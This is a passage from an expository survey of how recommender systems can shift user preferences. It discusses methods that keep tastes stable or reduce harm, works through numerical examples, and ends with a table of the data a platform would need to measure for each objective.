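Users therefore move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. The recommender can succeed with any item that has a positive score if it shows the item often enough. For η = 0.1, an item's score rises from 0.5 to about 0.97 after 20 showings. Total regret never exceeds about 17, however long the run, because the user's taste converges on the item. Many different users can end up with the same few tastes this way.

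Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose keeping the user's taste where it started, with reward p_t·p_0. This differs from scoring items by the initial taste. Suppose two items lie 20° on either side of the user's initial taste. Each scores 0.94 against that taste, so showing one of them forever scores the same as mixing them equally. But showing one forever moves the user's taste by 20°, while the mix can hold it in place.

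A mix works only if its items overlap enough with the user's taste that the average pull is strongest in that direction. If the two items were at right angles, with the user's taste halfway between them, and chance led to one being recommended more often, the resulting shift in taste would not tend to reverse, and the taste could end up anywhere between them. Dean and Morgenstern give a test for this condition and a way to compute the best mix. If the user's sensitivity declines over time and the recommender knows their initial taste, regret grows like log T.

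The theorem's conditions are severe, though. In the example with two items at 20°, its starting-time parameter exceeds 100 million for a run of a million rounds if the proof's unspecified constant is at its stated limit of 175. The guarantee then covers only users whose tastes hardly react to a recommendation. The method may well work under milder conditions.

Diversity constraints, such as the entropy requirement in the menu model, limit how concentrated a user's choices are, whatever the user's taste, so they can change that taste. If someone's taste matches one of the two items exactly, an equal mix will pull it 20° toward the middle. A platform that wants stable tastes has to fit the mix to each user, and some users will get a narrow one. Keeping tastes stable also preserves harmful ones.

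Limits on harm are more selective. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, consider a platform that never shows harmful content itself. If users reject its recommendations, they choose something from the wider internet, which may be harmful. The objective is

click probability − λ × probability of harm

where λ is the weight on harm. With fixed tastes, this penalty changes nothing. A click keeps the user away from harmful content, so the items with the most clicks also cause the least harm, and the best policy is to show them whatever λ is.

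That no longer holds when recommendations change the user's taste. Suppose users click video A 60% of the time and video B 50% of the time. When they look elsewhere instead, they choose harmful content 30% of the time after watching a lot of A, and 10% of the time after watching a lot of B. Harmful choices therefore make up 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the total for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. If λ is the weight given to harm, the objective is 0.6 − 0.12λ for A and 0.5 − 0.05λ for B, so B is better when λ is above about 1.4.

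A natural method is to find the best recommendations for the user's current taste, let the taste settle, and repeat. Chee and colleagues prove that this can be arbitrarily bad. In the example, the method holds the taste fixed at each step, so A always looks better because of its clicks, however large λ is. External regret fails in the same way when it holds the user's history fixed.

Chee and colleagues instead compute how a small change in the recommendations would shift the tastes users settle on, and adjust the policy accordingly. They tested this on simulated users based on MovieLens ratings, and used IMDb's parental guidelines to identify harmful films. Their policies did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. Because the users' reactions were simulated, the result supports the method but doesn't show that real tastes shift this way.

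A recommender can also make no suggestion. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, study suggestions for places to go, where a bad one wastes a trip. One of their rules allows a suggestion only if the probability that the outing is worth the travel meets a threshold. At 50%, the rule can allow outings that lose value on average, although the paper describes it as allowing outings with a nonnegative average value. For example, it allows an outing with a 60% chance of gaining 1 point and a 40% chance of losing 5, which loses 1.4 points on average.

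Their other rule limits how far a suggestion may fall short of the user's best alternative. The text describes that alternative as what the user would have chosen on their own, but the formula uses the best of all available activities. This makes the rule much stricter, because few people would find the best option without help.

### What a platform would have to measure

Clicks and viewing time are enough to measure engagement and the variety of a user's choices, but most other objectives in this table require more.

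| Objective | What the platform needs to know |
|---|---|
| Engagement as it occurs | Clicks or viewing time |
| Initial preferences | Tastes before the recommender influenced them, in enough detail to score later items |
| Final preferences | Tastes at the end, and how users would then score everything they saw earlier |
| Preferences under a reference policy | How the same users' tastes would have developed under that policy |
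| Improvement by every taste | Which tastes could arise, and how each would score the policy and inaction |
| Penalty on induced shift | Current and reference tastes, and how much weight a shift deserves |
| Stable taste of a learning user | What the user has tried, and limits on how slowly they learn |
| Considered preferences | A signal other than time spent, such as refusals or a button |
| Unchanged taste | The initial taste, and how each item moves it |
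| Diversity | The share of choices that each item or topic gets |
| Less harm | Which content is harmful, how often users find it elsewhere, and how recommendations affect that |

For existing users, "initial" preferences can only mean the ones they had when the platform started measuring, and years of recommendations may have already shaped their tastes by then. New users have less history with the service, but the platform also knows less about them.

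A platform can use a holdout group to see how tastes develop under a reference policy, though only on average. To compare policies, it could ask people in that group to rate a sample of what similar users saw from the main recommender. If the holdout group rated those items low and the main group rated them high, that would indicate that the recommender had changed what its users like. The platform would still have to decide which group's ratings to maximize.
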